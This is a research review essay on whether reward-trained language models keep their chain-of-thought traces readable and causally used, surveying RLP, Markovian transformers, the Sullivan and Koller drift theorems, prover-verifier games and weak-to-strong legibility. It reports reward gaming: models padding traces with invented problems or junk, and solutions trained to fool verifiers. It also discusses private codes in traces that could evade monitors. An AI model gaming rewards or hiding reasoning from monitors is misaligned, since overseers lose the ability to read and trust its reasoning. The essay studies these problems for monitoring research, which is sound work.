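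The judges also had no way to look up facts, so their grades reflect how accurate the text seemed. Gong and colleagues say the grades don't establish whether the text reflects the model's internal computation. GEM's training data includes an example of the factual errors this kind of grading can miss. For a query about the largest lake in Oklahoma, the reasoning includes an instruction to avoid man-made reservoirs, then names Lake Eufaula, which is a reservoir, as the largest natural lake. The document written to match this reasoning places the lake on the border between Oklahoma and Georgia, which aren't adjacent. Both texts are fluent, on topic and consistent enough with each other to serve as a training pair.

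A test with people would need little new material, because the reranker test already pairs each query with a relevant document and a decoy. Readers could see both documents, with or without the query's reasoning, and guess which one CoFree's vectors rank higher. If they guessed better with the reasoning, they would be learning something about the search from it.

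## Traces trained to predict the text that follows

CoFree's rewards require collected pairs of queries and relevant documents. Ordinary text needs no labels, because a prediction can be checked against the word that comes next. *RLP* (Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues, 2025) uses this check to reward reasoning on web pages, textbooks and academic papers.

### Rewarding a thought for the next token

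An RLP model reads the beginning of a document, writes a thought, and then assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. A second copy of the model assigns a probability to the same token without writing anything. The reward for a thought *c* is

$$r(c) = \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}, c) - \log \bar{p}(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

where *x*ₜ is the real next token, the text before it is *x*₍<ₜ₎, and the barred *p* belongs to the copy.

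If the copy gives the token a probability of 0.2 and the thought raises it to 0.4, the reward is ln 0.4 − ln 0.2 = ln 2, or about 0.69. A thought that lowers the probability to 0.1 gets a reward of about −0.69. Raising it from 0.90 to 0.95 gives a reward of only about 0.05, so the possible reward is largest where the next token is hard to guess.

After each update to the model, the copy's parameters move 0.1% of the way towards the model's. Hatamizadeh and colleagues argue that the model would drift too far from a frozen copy for a useful comparison, and that a copy with no lag would shrink the reward towards zero.

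Under the published formulas, though, the copy does not affect which thoughts training favours. The model writes 16 thoughts for each context, and the copy's log-probability is the same in all 16 rewards, so it cancels, as the hard-negative term does in GRACE's reward.

Suppose that after three different thoughts, a model gives a token probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.1. If the copy gives the token a probability of 0.2, the rewards are +0.69, 0 and −0.69. If the copy gives it 0.8, every thought has made the prediction worse, and the rewards are −0.69, −1.39 and −2.08. In both cases, the rewards differ from their mean by +0.69, 0 and −0.69.

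So training favours the best of the thoughts the model wrote, even when writing none would have been better. Hatamizadeh and colleagues defend this by arguing, correctly, that moving towards the least harmful thought still raises the expected reward. They also found that changing how quickly the copy updates moved average accuracy by up to 0.7 points. If their code matches their formulas, that difference is only variation between runs.

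### What RLP's thoughts contain

In the experiments, the model received a reward for only one randomly chosen token per document. After training on a billion tokens of general text, a small Qwen3 model's average on mathematics and science benchmarks rose from 30.3% to 36.0%, compared with 30.9% after ordinary pretraining on the same text. A 12-billion-parameter model's average rose from 42.8% to 61.3%.

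The researchers then gave all versions the same supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. RLP's lead over ordinary pretraining shrank to 2.6 points for the small model and 2.8 for the large one. Much of the large model's initial gain therefore probably came from something models also learn in later training, such as working through a problem before answering.

The limit on the length of a thought mattered a great deal:

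| Maximum thought length (tokens) | Average accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Untrained model | 34.0 |
| 64 | 11.5 |
| 512 | 24.7 |
| 1,024 | 38.9 |
| 2,048 | 42.2 |
| 4,096 | 42.2 |

When thoughts were limited to 512 tokens or fewer, the model performed worse after training than before. These limits only set a maximum length, so we can't tell from them whether the thoughts grew or shrank during training.

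Hatamizadeh and colleagues read 50 randomly chosen thoughts and found them grammatical, relevant and focused on what came next in the text. This is one of the few cases where people read the traces, but the readers had built the system, and they gave no ratings and did not compare the thoughts with ones from before training. The finding is still mildly reassuring, because RLP used no KL penalty to limit drift in the language. Adding one lowered average accuracy by just under a point. But some runs lasted only 200 steps, which may have been too few for the language to drift much.

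The paper's one example is a news article about a school ornament competition, cut off after "The four winning classes will". According to the thought, the article is covering contest logistics and the next sentence will probably add a detail, such as what the winning classes receive. This could help a person predict the text, but it may have helped the model simply because it contains "receive", a likely next word. The paper gives neither the actual next word nor the thought's reward.

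### When the trace nearly disappears

*Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning* (Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar reward with a longer target. The model writes a trace, and the reward is the log-probability of an entire reference answer.

When the answers were mathematical proofs, a Llama model's traces fell from 474 tokens to 9, and a Qwen model's from 226 to 5. These counts include formatting tokens, so almost nothing was left to read. By the end, the Llama model predicted the proofs about as well as a copy fine-tuned on the proofs with no trace (average log-probability per token of −1.112 versus −1.113).

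On problems with short answers, the traces shrank at first and then recovered. Llama's started at 327 tokens and ended at 299, while Qwen's grew from 222 to 381. The traces also helped the model answer these problems. On the MATH benchmark, Llama answered 43% of problems correctly after this training, compared with 14% after fine-tuning without traces.

Kwiatkowski and colleagues have a good explanation for the initial drop. Before training, longer traces tended to come with lower probabilities for the correct answer, so the reward favoured short ones. They are less sure why the traces never recovered on proofs. One of their suggestions is that the model can do its computation while writing a long answer, so it doesn't need a separate trace.

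The training method may also matter. RLP applies its updates only to the tokens of the thought, whereas Kwiatkowski and colleagues use an update that changes the trace and also directly raises the probability of the reference answer. Their model can therefore learn to predict a proof without help from the trace. To test this idea, they first taught a model to write proofs after a trace. Its traces then kept their length, but its predictions were no better than those of plain fine-tuning.

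They also tried to keep the traces from shrinking, either with a penalty for each token short of a minimum length or with a stronger KL penalty. Both methods prevented the shrinkage but made performance worse. Traces may still help with long answers, though. Kwiatkowski and colleagues point out that an earlier experiment, which trained for about ten times as long, eventually beat fine-tuning.

### Forecasts, and an anecdote about forced length

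A penalty can keep a trace long even when the model has no use for it. The most direct account I have found of what fills such a trace is an anecdote from an online forum. A user described training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prediction markets, where people bet on future events. The traces got shorter during training, which the user attributed to the task being too hard for the model to reason about productively.

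The user then added a penalty for traces outside a window of 800 to 1,200 tokens, and the language became strange. The surviving sample is about whether Nintendo will announce a console before a certain date, and it includes the phrase "a logical space open around company strain to move past uncertainty". A looser window around 600 tokens produced normal text, while one around 1,600, the average length at the start, produced complete gibberish. Sampling at a higher temperature, which makes unlikely words more common, made the gibberish appear sooner.

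A model forced to keep writing would plausibly produce filler, but the user was studying something else and says the logs were deleted, so nobody can check how often this happened or whether the forecasts got worse. Controlled experiments with length budgets on school mathematics are better evidence.

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) report strange language in the same kind of task, though without a length window, in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on questions from the prediction market Polymarket. The reward was minus the squared error of the forecast, so if the model gives an event an 80% chance, it gets −0.04 when the event happens and −0.64 when it doesn't.

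One of Turtel and colleagues' runs switched from English to Chinese in the middle of a sentence about an American football player. It also produced broken fragments such as "They talk about the theme, ticket distribution, and guests, but t". Their reward, like any outcome reward, scores a garbled trace the same as a careful one if both end in the same answer, such as 70%. The KL penalty was also weaker than it looks, because they regularly reset the reference model to the current model, which slows drift but doesn't keep the text close to the original model's.

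To address this, they scored the text itself. They subtracted reward for gibberish, out-of-place foreign text and a missing explanation, and could add reward for a good explanation. Gibberish became less common in a larger run with these penalties, but some fragments remained. They give no counts, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

### Hiding the question

Kwiatkowski and colleagues' traces could vanish because the model still had the question in front of it when it predicted the answer. Viteri, Lamparth and colleagues (2024), in *Markovian Transformers for Informative Language Modeling*, take the question away. The model reads the question and writes a trace of limited length, and then has to predict the answer from the trace alone. (In a Markov process, the next step depends only on the current state, which here is the trace.)

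The reward is the log-probability of the correct answer given the trace, minus the log-probability that a frozen model gives the same answer after its own trace. As in RLP, the frozen model's term cancels when the trainer compares traces for the same question. As in Kwiatkowski and colleagues' method, the update also trains the model directly to predict the answer.

Hiding the question from the predictor rewards traces that contain information about the answer. Suppose the answer could be any of 100 numbers, all equally likely. A trace that offers only general advice leaves the predictor with a 1% chance of getting it right, a log-probability of −4.6. A trace that works out the answer might raise that to 90%, or −0.1, so a blank trace is one of the worst the model can write. If the predictor could see the question and already had a 90% chance of getting it right, the same worked-out trace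 would add almost nothing.

For example, when asked to add fifteen numbers, the untrained model writes advice about adding in groups and runs out of space before adding anything. The trained model writes "1 + 47 = 48. 48 + 35 = 83" and continues to the correct total of 761, then fills the remaining space with a stray remark that starts with "Spoiler".

But this design doesn't require the traces to be in English. The model reads its own traces, so it could give words private meanings, like the translators' "punk" for "child". The length limit may encourage such a code. Llama's vocabulary has about 128,000 tokens, so a code that used them all equally would carry about 17 bits per token, while ordinary English carries a few.

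Viteri and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but give two reasons to doubt it. First, they use a KL penalty with a weight of 0.1, a hundred times DeepRetrieval's, which discourages odd wording. Second, they argue that a model can't solve a hard problem just by reading it, so it has to work out the answer in the trace and has no finished answer to encode at the start. The second reason is weaker for easy questions, where the model could settle on an answer first and then write a justification. Viteri and colleagues say they can't rule that out.

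One of their example traces includes a fragment that seems to serve only the predictor. The model had to continue a Wikipedia article on cell death from a 50-token trace instead of the article itself. The source text stops in the middle of the word "and", so the real continuation starts with "d". The trained trace summarises the article in plain English and keeps the stranded "an". A reader would take the "an" for a typo, but it may well help the model predict the "d".

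### Damaged traces and other readers

Viteri and colleagues trained a second model in the same way except that it could see the question when it answered. They then damaged both models' traces by deleting tokens, replacing characters or digits, or cutting off the beginning or end. The last column shows how much more accuracy the model that couldn't see the question lost than the one that could, averaged over all kinds and levels of damage.

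| | Untrained (%) | Question visible (%) | Question hidden (%) | Extra loss from damage (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 36.1 | 78.6 | 79.9 | 25.0 |
| SVAMP (simple word problems) | 18.0 | 43.3 | 42.3 | 11.2 |
| GSM8K (grade-school mathematics) | 19.6 | 63.3 | 57.1 | 5.3 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 21.4 | 68.7 | 55.5 | 4.4 |
| Adding fifteen numbers | 1.0 | 97.0 | 98.0 | −1.5 |

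Hiding the question lowered accuracy only slightly, except on MMLU. The gains over the untrained model are partly due to answer format, since the untrained model's 21.4% on MMLU is below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. The method also doesn't work everywhere. A Qwen3 model trained this way reached 71.6% on GSM8K but only 0.5% on the addition problems.

The Wikipedia task follows the same pattern as most of the table. The model without the source text lost 0.24 more in log-probability than the model that had it when 20% of the trace was damaged, and 0.98 more when all of it was damaged. The 0.98 gap means its probability for the real continuation fell by an extra factor of about 2.7.

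This confirms that the trace is causally important to the model that can't see the question, but that result was almost guaranteed, because destroying the whole trace leaves that model with no information about the problem, while the other model still has the question. The results on addition problems are more surprising. Replacing a fifth of the trace's characters eliminated roughly half of the correct answers for both models, so a model can rely heavily on the trace even when it can see the question.

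Damaging a trace written in a private code would also produce wrong answers, so Viteri and colleagues tested separately for such a code. They gave Llama's traces for GSM8K to three other models, Mistral, Phi-3.5 and GPT-2, and measured how well each predicted the correct answer. As Llama trained, its traces helped all three models predict the answer better, averaged over three runs. In the Wikipedia task, Mistral's traces became more useful to Llama across six runs. The paper presents these results as curves, without a table of accuracies.

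The test with GPT-2 is the most interesting because the model is small and old. Viteri and colleagues argue that it couldn't decode a sophisticated hidden message, and I think they're right. CoFree's text also helped encoders that hadn't trained with it, which fits their argument.

It's less clear what the other models got from the reasoning. The published GSM8K trace, about two frogs, ends by stating the answer, that the larger one weighs 108 pounds more. A weak model can copy that number without following the earlier steps, even if they are nonsense. Removing the final answer from each trace before passing it on would distinguish copying the answer from following the steps, but Viteri and colleagues don't report doing that.

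Traces that help other models may not help people. All these models learned from large amounts of similar text, so they may share reading habits that people lack, and the stranded "an" could help several of them at once. In Lazaridou and colleagues' image game, human listeners did worse than the model listener, and the same could happen here. I'd expect a smaller gap, though, because that listener had trained with its speaker and Mistral and GPT-2 had not. The published traces are easy enough to follow, but Viteri and colleagues leave studies with human readers to future work.

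### A gain for which reader?

Viteri and colleagues say explicitly that whether a trace is informative depends on who or what reads it. In an appendix, they imagine a model that watches a vault through a camera and writes messages about what it has seen. Its reward would depend on how well a person reading the messages can predict the next camera frames. Messages in a private code would earn no reward, because the person couldn't use them.

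Nobody has run that experiment. In RLP and in Viteri and colleagues' own training, the same model writes the trace and uses it to predict the text. The reward rises whenever the trace improves that prediction, whether through a clear argument, a well-placed keyword or half a word. Such a reward can guarantee at most that the trace helps the model predict. If a person can also learn from it, that is because the model already wrote like people before this training, and the training didn't change its writing much.

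## Grade-school mathematics: the readability of reward-trained and supervised traces

To see how much a reward changes a model's writing, Sullivan and Koller compared a reward-trained model with a copy of the same model trained on human examples. They used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and tested how well other models could follow each model's traces. They also proved three theorems about how far each kind of training can let a model's language drift. The experiment is modest evidence that rewards can make traces harder to follow. The theorems support much less than Sullivan and Koller conclude from them.

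### Drift as a distance from human language

The definition starts from a distribution *P* over everything people might write in reply to a problem *x*, meaning both a trace *z* and an answer *y*. The model π has its own probabilities for the same texts. Language drift is the KL divergence between the two, averaged over problems:

$$\mathrm{LD}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{(z,y)\sim P(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\log \frac{P(z,y \mid x)}{\pi(z,y \mid x)}\right]$$

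This measure averages over what people write, whereas the usual KL penalty averages over the model's own outputs. Drift therefore grows when the model becomes unlikely to write something that people do write. A model that always gave the same ordinary solution would have infinite drift, because it would never write any of the other solutions people write.

Sullivan and Koller prove that under RLVR, drift can grow without limit while the reward never falls below its starting value. They take a hypothetical model that always writes the trace people would be least likely to write, then gives the best answer, and they mix it into the starting model in larger and larger proportions. The reward never falls because it doesn't depend on the trace, while the probability of every other trace approaches zero.

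The proof would work equally well with the trace people are most likely to write, so it doesn't distinguish strange writing from monotonous writing. It also covers only what the reward permits, and Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that RLVR doesn't cause drift by itself.

For SFT, drift provably has a finite upper limit under certain conditions. The supervised loss is a divergence between the example texts and the model, plus a constant. If training never raises this loss above its starting value, the model can't stop writing the kinds of text found in the examples. Drift is then limited if the examples come from a distribution that gives every human text some probability.

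A finite limit can be very large. This one includes the largest ratio between how often people write a text and how often the example distribution produces it. If people write some solution once in a million times and the example distribution produces it once in a trillion, the largest ratio is at least a million. Sullivan and Koller point out that a particular supervised run could therefore drift further than a particular RLVR run.

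By the remaining theorem, any cap on drift during RLVR, however generous, excludes some model that earns more reward than the best model it allows. The model with the highest possible reward always gives the best answer. People sometimes give other answers, so this model has infinite drift and no cap allows it. Mixing a little of it into the best permitted model raises the reward, so the mixture must exceed the cap, or the permitted model wouldn't have been the best. Sullivan and Koller take this to suggest that developers can't make traces easier to monitor without harming performance, at least when they use RLVR on problems at the frontier.

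### Why a better answer counts as drift

In that last proof, the infinite drift comes entirely from the answers. The chain rule for KL divergence splits the total for each problem into a part for the trace and a part for the answer given the trace:

$$D\big(P(z,y)\,\|\,\pi(z,y)\big) = D\big(P(z)\,\|\,\pi(z)\big) + \mathbb{E}_{z\sim P}\,D\big(P(y \mid z)\,\|\,\pi(y \mid z)\big)$$

Suppose a model writes traces with exactly the probabilities that people do, which makes the trace part zero. After any given trace, people answer correctly half the time and the model 99% of the time. Counting all wrong answers as one, the answer part is

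$$0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.99} + 0.5\ln\frac{0.5}{0.01} \approx 1.61 \text{ nats}$$

At 99.9% accuracy, the total drift would be 2.76 nats (the unit for divergences that use natural logarithms), and it keeps growing as the errors disappear. The reward has nearly doubled, but the traces haven't changed. Capping total drift therefore limits the reward, although capping drift in the traces alone doesn't have to.

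Sullivan and Koller reply that the trace's meaning has then shifted, even though its words haven't. This is a fair point in some cases. If a trace reaches 16 and the model answers 18, someone relying on the trace would wrongly expect the model to answer 16. But the words may still mean what they always did, and the model may have stopped relying on a mistaken trace. That would be a loss of causal importance rather than a change in language, though it would also matter to someone monitoring the model.

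The reply doesn't help with a model that only makes fewer mistakes than people. Suppose half of all human solutions are right and every trace fully determines its answer. A model could write right solutions 99% of the time, in the same proportions relative to each other as people do. The divergence is again 1.61 nats, this time all in the trace part. A person might have written any of the model's traces, and their meaning hasn't changed, but a cap of 1.5 nats would rule the model out.

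The theorem is correct, but its measure of drift includes improvement at mathematics, so it gives no reason to think that readable traces must reduce accuracy. They might in practice, but Sullivan and Koller haven't yet tested this.

### Guessing the answer from part of the trace

Their experiment is about the other two theorems and doesn't depend on this measure of drift, which nobody could calculate without knowing the full distribution of human writing. They trained three base models, which had learned only to continue text: Llama and Gemma models with about a billion parameters each and a Qwen model with 1.5 billion. They chose weak models so that GSM8K would be hard for them and could stand in for the problems that larger models find difficult. GSM8K also comes with written solutions for the models to imitate during SFT.

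After searching for good settings, they trained each model with RLVR and with SFT, using five random seeds for each method. They kept the version from each run that scored best on 128 held-out problems.

Each trace was cut at ten points, from 0% to 90% of its length, and each piece was given to three small instruction-trained models. These models didn't see the question, so they couldn't solve the problem from scratch. They had to guess the answer given by the model that wrote the trace, whether or not it was correct. For example, if a piece says that Sarah spent $12 on notebooks and $4 on pens, a model can guess that the final answer is $16.

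Sullivan and Koller call this trace legibility. It is closer to sufficiency, because a reader has to reach a definite answer. A clearly written trace whose decisive step comes only in the last line would score poorly.

The table shows accuracy, then the difference in readers' success between traces from the two kinds of training. A negative number means the RLVR traces were harder to follow.

| | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
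|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy after RLVR (%) | 23 | 12 | 79 |
| Accuracy after SFT (%) | 32 | 24 | 63 |
| Outside readers, best versions | −0.24 | −0.17 | 0.02 |
| Outside readers, equal performance | −0.28 | −0.18 | 0.01 |
| Sibling readers, best versions | −0.17 | −0.09 | 0.56 |
| Sibling readers, equal performance | −0.15 | −0.14 | 0.39 |

These differences are areas between two curves, not percentages. If each step from one cut to the next counts as one unit, −0.24 over nine steps is an average gap of just under three percentage points. If each step counts as a tenth, the average gap is 27 points. But Qwen's 0.56 would then mean an average gap of 62 points, which is implausible because hardly any reader can guess the answer from the early cuts. The first interpretation is therefore much more likely, and it would make the effect real but small.

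SFT produced more accurate Llama and Gemma models than RLVR did, and more accurate models might write clearer solutions. To control for this, Sullivan and Koller repeated the comparison using the earlier version from each SFT run whose accuracy was closest to the RLVR model's. For Qwen, where RLVR did better, they used earlier RLVR versions instead. The gaps in these comparisons, shown in the equal-performance rows, are about the same as before, so differences in accuracy don't explain them.

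For the sibling rows, the readers were the other four runs of the same model with the same training method. If reward training always pushed Llama towards the same odd style, these runs should have read each other's traces easily. They didn't, and Sullivan and Koller conclude that each run drifts in its own direction, which would make drift hard to predict.

The numbers only weakly support this. Relative to SFT, Llama's RLVR traces lost less with siblings as readers (−0.17) than with outsiders (−0.24), which is consistent with a partly shared style. The readers' own ability also matters. Qwen's siblings were better at mathematics after RLVR than after SFT, and their advantage shrank from 0.56 to 0.39 when performance was equal.

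### What the harder traces look like

The published examples are readable. In one problem, Siobhan has 2 fewer jewels than Aaron, who has 25. The reward-trained Llama writes "2 - 25 = 23", following the word order of the question. The subtraction is backwards, but the answer is right and the reasoning is easy to follow.

Another problem asks how many sheep three cities have together. The reward-trained Llama adds 80 and 160 and wrongly labels the result, 240, as the total for all three, then adds Seattle's 20 sheep to reach 260. The supervised version adds all three numbers at once. A reader who saw the reward-trained trace only up to the wrong label would naturally guess 240, so mislabelled sums like this could explain part of the gap even where the language is ordinary.

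Supervised traces can also be poor. In a problem about a traffic jam, the supervised Gemma model reaches the correct answer, 5, after writing two false equations, 10 − 15 = 5 and 15 − 15 = 5. The reward-trained Gemma model labels the final sum oddly, but its arithmetic is correct and easier to follow.

The study also compares RLVR only with SFT, with no baseline from before either kind of training. SFT trained the model to copy human-written solutions to these same problems, and the readers may well have learned from similar solutions. The gap could mean that the reward made the traces worse, that the human examples made them better, or both. Yu and colleagues found that supervised training on a small set of good traces before RLVR substantially raised both causal importance and sufficiency, so good examples do seem to help. Fine-tuning a model on correct solutions written by another model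 would show whether the gap comes from the human text or the training method.

*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used human readers to compare a model's solutions before and after reward training. The researchers took a model from the GPT-4 family that had some extra training on mathematics, including human-written derivations, and rewarded it only for correct answers to grade-school problems. The solutions grew longer as the model began to solve each problem in several ways, and later became largely unintelligible, though the answers were still right.

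They then gave human contractors 45 seconds per solution to judge whether it was valid. The contractors could reliably judge the starting model's solutions, but they were slower and less accurate with the trained model's, most of all on questions the model couldn't reliably solve. The time limit makes any long solution harder to judge, so part of the decline may be due to length. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that rewarding a model only for correct answers can make its reasoning less useful to people. Sullivan and Koller capped outputs at 256 tokens, which left little room for solutions to grow this long.

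### Whether new problems bring new language

Qwen's traces were about equally easy to follow after either kind of training. Sullivan and Koller hypothesise that this depends on whether the model can already solve the problems. If it can, RLVR only has to make its successful methods more frequent, and earlier research suggests that reinforcement learning favours such small changes. A model that has to discover a method can also find new ways of writing as it explores, and the reward does nothing to keep its writing the same.

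Before training, none of the three models stopped after answering. They went on to invent and answer more questions until they ran out of space, and the scoring program took the last answer it found. Counting correct first answers as well gives an estimate of how many problems each model could already solve. Qwen's first answer was correct in 41% of cases and its last in another 20%, so it could already solve about 61% of the problems. Roughly two thirds of its improvement came from learning to stop. Llama could solve only about 8% at the start and Gemma about 3%, so both had to learn more of the mathematics.

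The pattern fits the hypothesis, but three models are too few to establish it. Gemma had the most to learn, yet its traces degraded less than Llama's. Sullivan and Koller suggest that Gemma rarely received a reward, so training changed it less. That's plausible, but it means the hypothesis could have fit the results whichever of the two models' traces degraded more.

A better test would keep the model the same and change the difficulty. *When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) comes close. The researchers trained a Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K problems translated into Korean. After 2,000 steps, 94.0% of the words in its traces were still Korean. When they mixed in harder problems, the Korean share fell to 14.5%, with most of the rest in English, and accuracy rose from 43.1% to 47.5%. On MATH500, a harder test, accuracy rose from 27.1% to 46.7% and the traces were 2.1% Korean.

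The switch from Korean to English begins by chance, when some of the sampled traces drift into English. Those traces reach the right answer more often, so training favours them. This supports a link between difficulty and drift, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that training produces a new language, because the model fell back on the language it already reasoned in best. The English traces are easier to read for anyone who knows English but not Korean, so whether legibility improved depends on the reader.

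This work also shows that limiting drift can reduce accuracy. When a Llama model was trained on Ukrainian problems, the share of Ukrainian words in its traces fell from about 83% to 0.3%, while its accuracy rose by 17.1 points to 70.9%. An additional reward for staying in Ukrainian, similar to one that DeepSeek used for DeepSeek-R1, almost entirely prevented the switch to English but led to lower accuracy than training without it, because the model reasoned better in English. In Chinese, which it handled better than Ukrainian, the same model gained 7.4 points without the extra reward, and its traces stayed 94.1% Chinese. The trade-off therefore depends on the model and the language, whereas the theorem implies that it is universal.

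### Temperature, KL rewards and length budgets

Sullivan and Koller's traces are mild cases of illegibility. In *Exploring Reinforcement Learning Effects on Chain-of-Thought Legibility*, an autumn 2025 project from the SPAR research programme, researchers tried to produce models whose reasoning was unreadable but still worked, so that others could study them. They took small Qwen models that had learned to imitate DeepSeek-R1's traces, trained them further on mathematics with GRPO, and had a language model grade the readability of some of the results.

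Sampling training outputs at a high temperature was the most effective way to make traces less readable. At a temperature of 1.5, with a bonus for unpredictable text, several runs produced more and more stray tokens while their accuracy on GSM8K held steady or improved. One trace, about saving up for a phone, is full of programming terms and fragments of several scripts, but the two calculations needed for the answer, $800 − $240 = $560 and $560 / $80 = 7 weeks, are intact and in the right order. Runs at a temperature of 1.3, or without the bonus, produced few or no stray tokens.

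A model can keep writing junk after the conditions that caused it are removed. After training on about 64,000 problems at a temperature of 1.5, this time with no bonus, one model also wrote some junk at a normal temperature. One line of its reasoning begins "FFFFFF need to find the total number of walnut trees".

After reading examples, the researchers concluded that the model had learned to ignore the junk, since the reasoning needed for the answer was always there in plain English. They did not test this with an experiment, but they suggest training one copy of the original model on the unedited outputs and another on the outputs with the junk removed, then comparing the two. They also say a model might start using such tokens in its reasoning if trained for longer.

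Independent runs produced some of the same stray tokens, including "Schedulers" and "Illuminate". Sullivan and Koller concluded instead that every run drifts in its own direction, but the models and temperatures differed too much for either result to refute the other.

The researchers also reversed the KL penalty to reward models for moving away from the original model. Many of these models solved the problem in clear English and then added hundreds of meaningless characters, such as "!$" repeated. This was the easiest way to increase the divergence without risking the answer. At a low temperature of 0.3, the reasoning of models with the same incentive often stayed fully readable. These runs illustrate the problem with Sullivan and Koller's definition, since a model can move far from a reference distribution while its reasoning stays as clear as before.

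Length budgets didn't produce a private shorthand either. The researchers told a 7-billion-parameter model how many tokens to use and reduced its reward the further its response was from that length. After a short training run, its responses to problems with a 10-token budget averaged about 270 tokens, and 86.5% of its answers were correct, compared with 88.8% for a 500-token budget. With the 500-token budget, it sometimes padded its response by making up a "Problem 2" from its instructions and then saying that the problem seemed incomplete.

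Longer training on a 50-token budget made the model write exactly 50 tokens and stop reasoning. When asked by how many metres one runner beats another, it wrote that the speeds were known, then stated three times that the result was 14, although the correct answer is 56. When the researchers lowered the budget gradually in another run, responses shrank to about 180 tokens and stayed mostly readable, but accuracy fell from a peak of 80% to 47%.

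The mathematics model's padding was silly but readable, whereas the forum user's forecasting model became incoherent when a penalty kept its traces long. But the mathematics model was trained only briefly on the 500-token budget, and arithmetic gives a model something definite to write about, which a forecast about a games console may not. The evidence is more consistent for short budgets, where a model of this size seems to lose its reasoning before it learns to compress it.

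### Strong writers and weak readers

Sullivan and Koller's reader models were about as small as the writers, but a monitor will often be weaker than the model it checks, because running a strong model on every trace is expensive. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) tested whether weak models can follow traces from much stronger ones. They collected about 84,000 traces from 12 openly available reasoning models, covering competition mathematics, graduate-level science questions and logic puzzles from the American law school admission test.

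They used only traces that led to a correct answer. They gave a weak model the beginning of a trace, cut off at different points, and had it finish the problem. They call the weak model's average accuracy over all the cut-off points transfer utility. For example, if a weak model succeeded 20% of the time after a quarter of the trace, 40% after half, 60% after three quarters and 80% after all of it, the transfer utility over those four points would be 50%.

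In this test, as in the one Viteri and colleagues ran with other models as readers, a weak model can copy an answer that the trace has already stated. To address this weakness, Roytburg and colleagues recalculated the scores using only the part of each trace before the correct answer first appeared, and the ranking of the models changed little.

More accurate models tended to score lower on transfer utility, with a correlation of −0.39. The most accurate, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, answered 81% of questions correctly but ranked 11th of 12 on this measure. Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the strongest and most efficient reasoners are the hardest for weak models to follow.

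That is too strong as a general statement. Kimi-K2-Thinking had the third-highest accuracy and the best transfer utility. DeepSeek-R1 had almost the same accuracy and ranked third in transfer utility, while Magistral-Small, with average accuracy, ranked last. The twelve models' overall ranks alone give a correlation of only about −0.17. The published range around the −0.39 is narrow (−0.42 to −0.36), but it can't account for the small number of models, and another twelve might give a different result.

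The models also come from different companies and differ in size, training data and method, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reward training. Style seems to matter a good deal. GPT-OSS-120B writes concise traces, while Kimi-K2-Thinking and DeepSeek-R1 write long, repetitive ones. The longer traces leave fewer gaps for a weak reader to fill, though a person might well prefer the shorter ones.

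Roytburg and colleagues also had weak models judge whether complete traces were correct, which is closer to what a monitor does. On mathematics, the weak judges raised fewer false alarms on traces from models with higher transfer utility. Transfer utility's correlation with precision, the share of flagged traces that were wrong, was 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for natural ones. Accounting for trace length lowered these figures to 0.84 and 0.48. On the science questions, no relationship remained after accounting for length. A weak model can't confirm a chemistry fact it never learned, even if it can check a sum for itself.

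None of these readers were people, and Roytburg and colleagues say that legibility to people could differ from legibility to models. The best evidence that the two are connected comes from Kirchner and colleagues, who went on to train their model to write for smaller ones. They first trained a much smaller model, the verifier, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. They then trained the large model, rewarding it half the time for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. The rest of the time, they asked it for wrong solutions and rewarded those that fooled the verifier, so that the next verifier could learn from them.

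Over several rounds, human contractors became faster and more accurate at judging the solutions that were meant to be correct. By the end, they judged these solutions as well as they had judged the starting model's. The trained model solved far more problems than the starting model but fewer than the version rewarded only for correctness, a gap that Kirchner and colleagues call a legibility tax.

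Verifiers worked well when they were trained with between a thousandth and about a sixtieth of the computation used to train the large model. A verifier equal in size to the large model led to solutions that were accurate but hard to read, and one ten thousand times smaller made training unstable. Kirchner and colleagues note that better settings might have fixed either problem.

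## Whether the answer depends on the trace

To find out whether a model's answer depends on its trace, researchers have to change the trace and see whether the answer changes. Yu and colleagues built one metric on this idea and a second on how much information a trace gives another model. They tracked both during reward training.

### Two metrics and two invented traces

Causal Importance of Reasoning (CIR) measures how the model's confidence in its answer changes as it reads more of its own trace. The model first writes a trace of *T* tokens and an answer. The researchers then cut the trace after token *k*, make the model answer immediately, and record *p*ₖ, the probability it gives to its original answer. After the whole trace, this probability is *p*_T. The score is

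$$\mathrm{CIR} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_k)\,\|\,\mathrm{Bernoulli}(p_T)\big)$$

Each Bernoulli distribution describes a yes-or-no event, here whether the model gives that answer. JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric variant of the KL divergence. In bits, it ranges from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap.

Suppose a user asks a model what four pens cost at $3 each, and the model writes the trace "There are four pens at $3 each. Four times three gives 12." This reads well, but if the model gives 12 a probability of 98% wherever we cut the trace, CIR is 0, which means the model isn't using the trace.

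Suppose a puzzle has three suspects, Anna, Ben and Carla. The trace goes through the clues and ends with "So it was the second person mentioned." The model gives Ben a probability of 10% during the first half of the trace and 90% during the second half. The divergence between these probabilities is 0.53 bits, so CIR is about 0.27. The model uses this trace, but a reader could not name the culprit from the trace alone.

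Sufficiency of Reasoning (SR) detects that second problem. A program deletes any exact copy of the answer from the trace *t*, leaving *t*′. A verifier, the language model GPT-4o-mini, then follows the trace to an answer twice, once with the question *q* and once without it:

$$\mathrm{SR} = \mathbf{1}\big[\,v(q,t') = v(t')\,\big]$$

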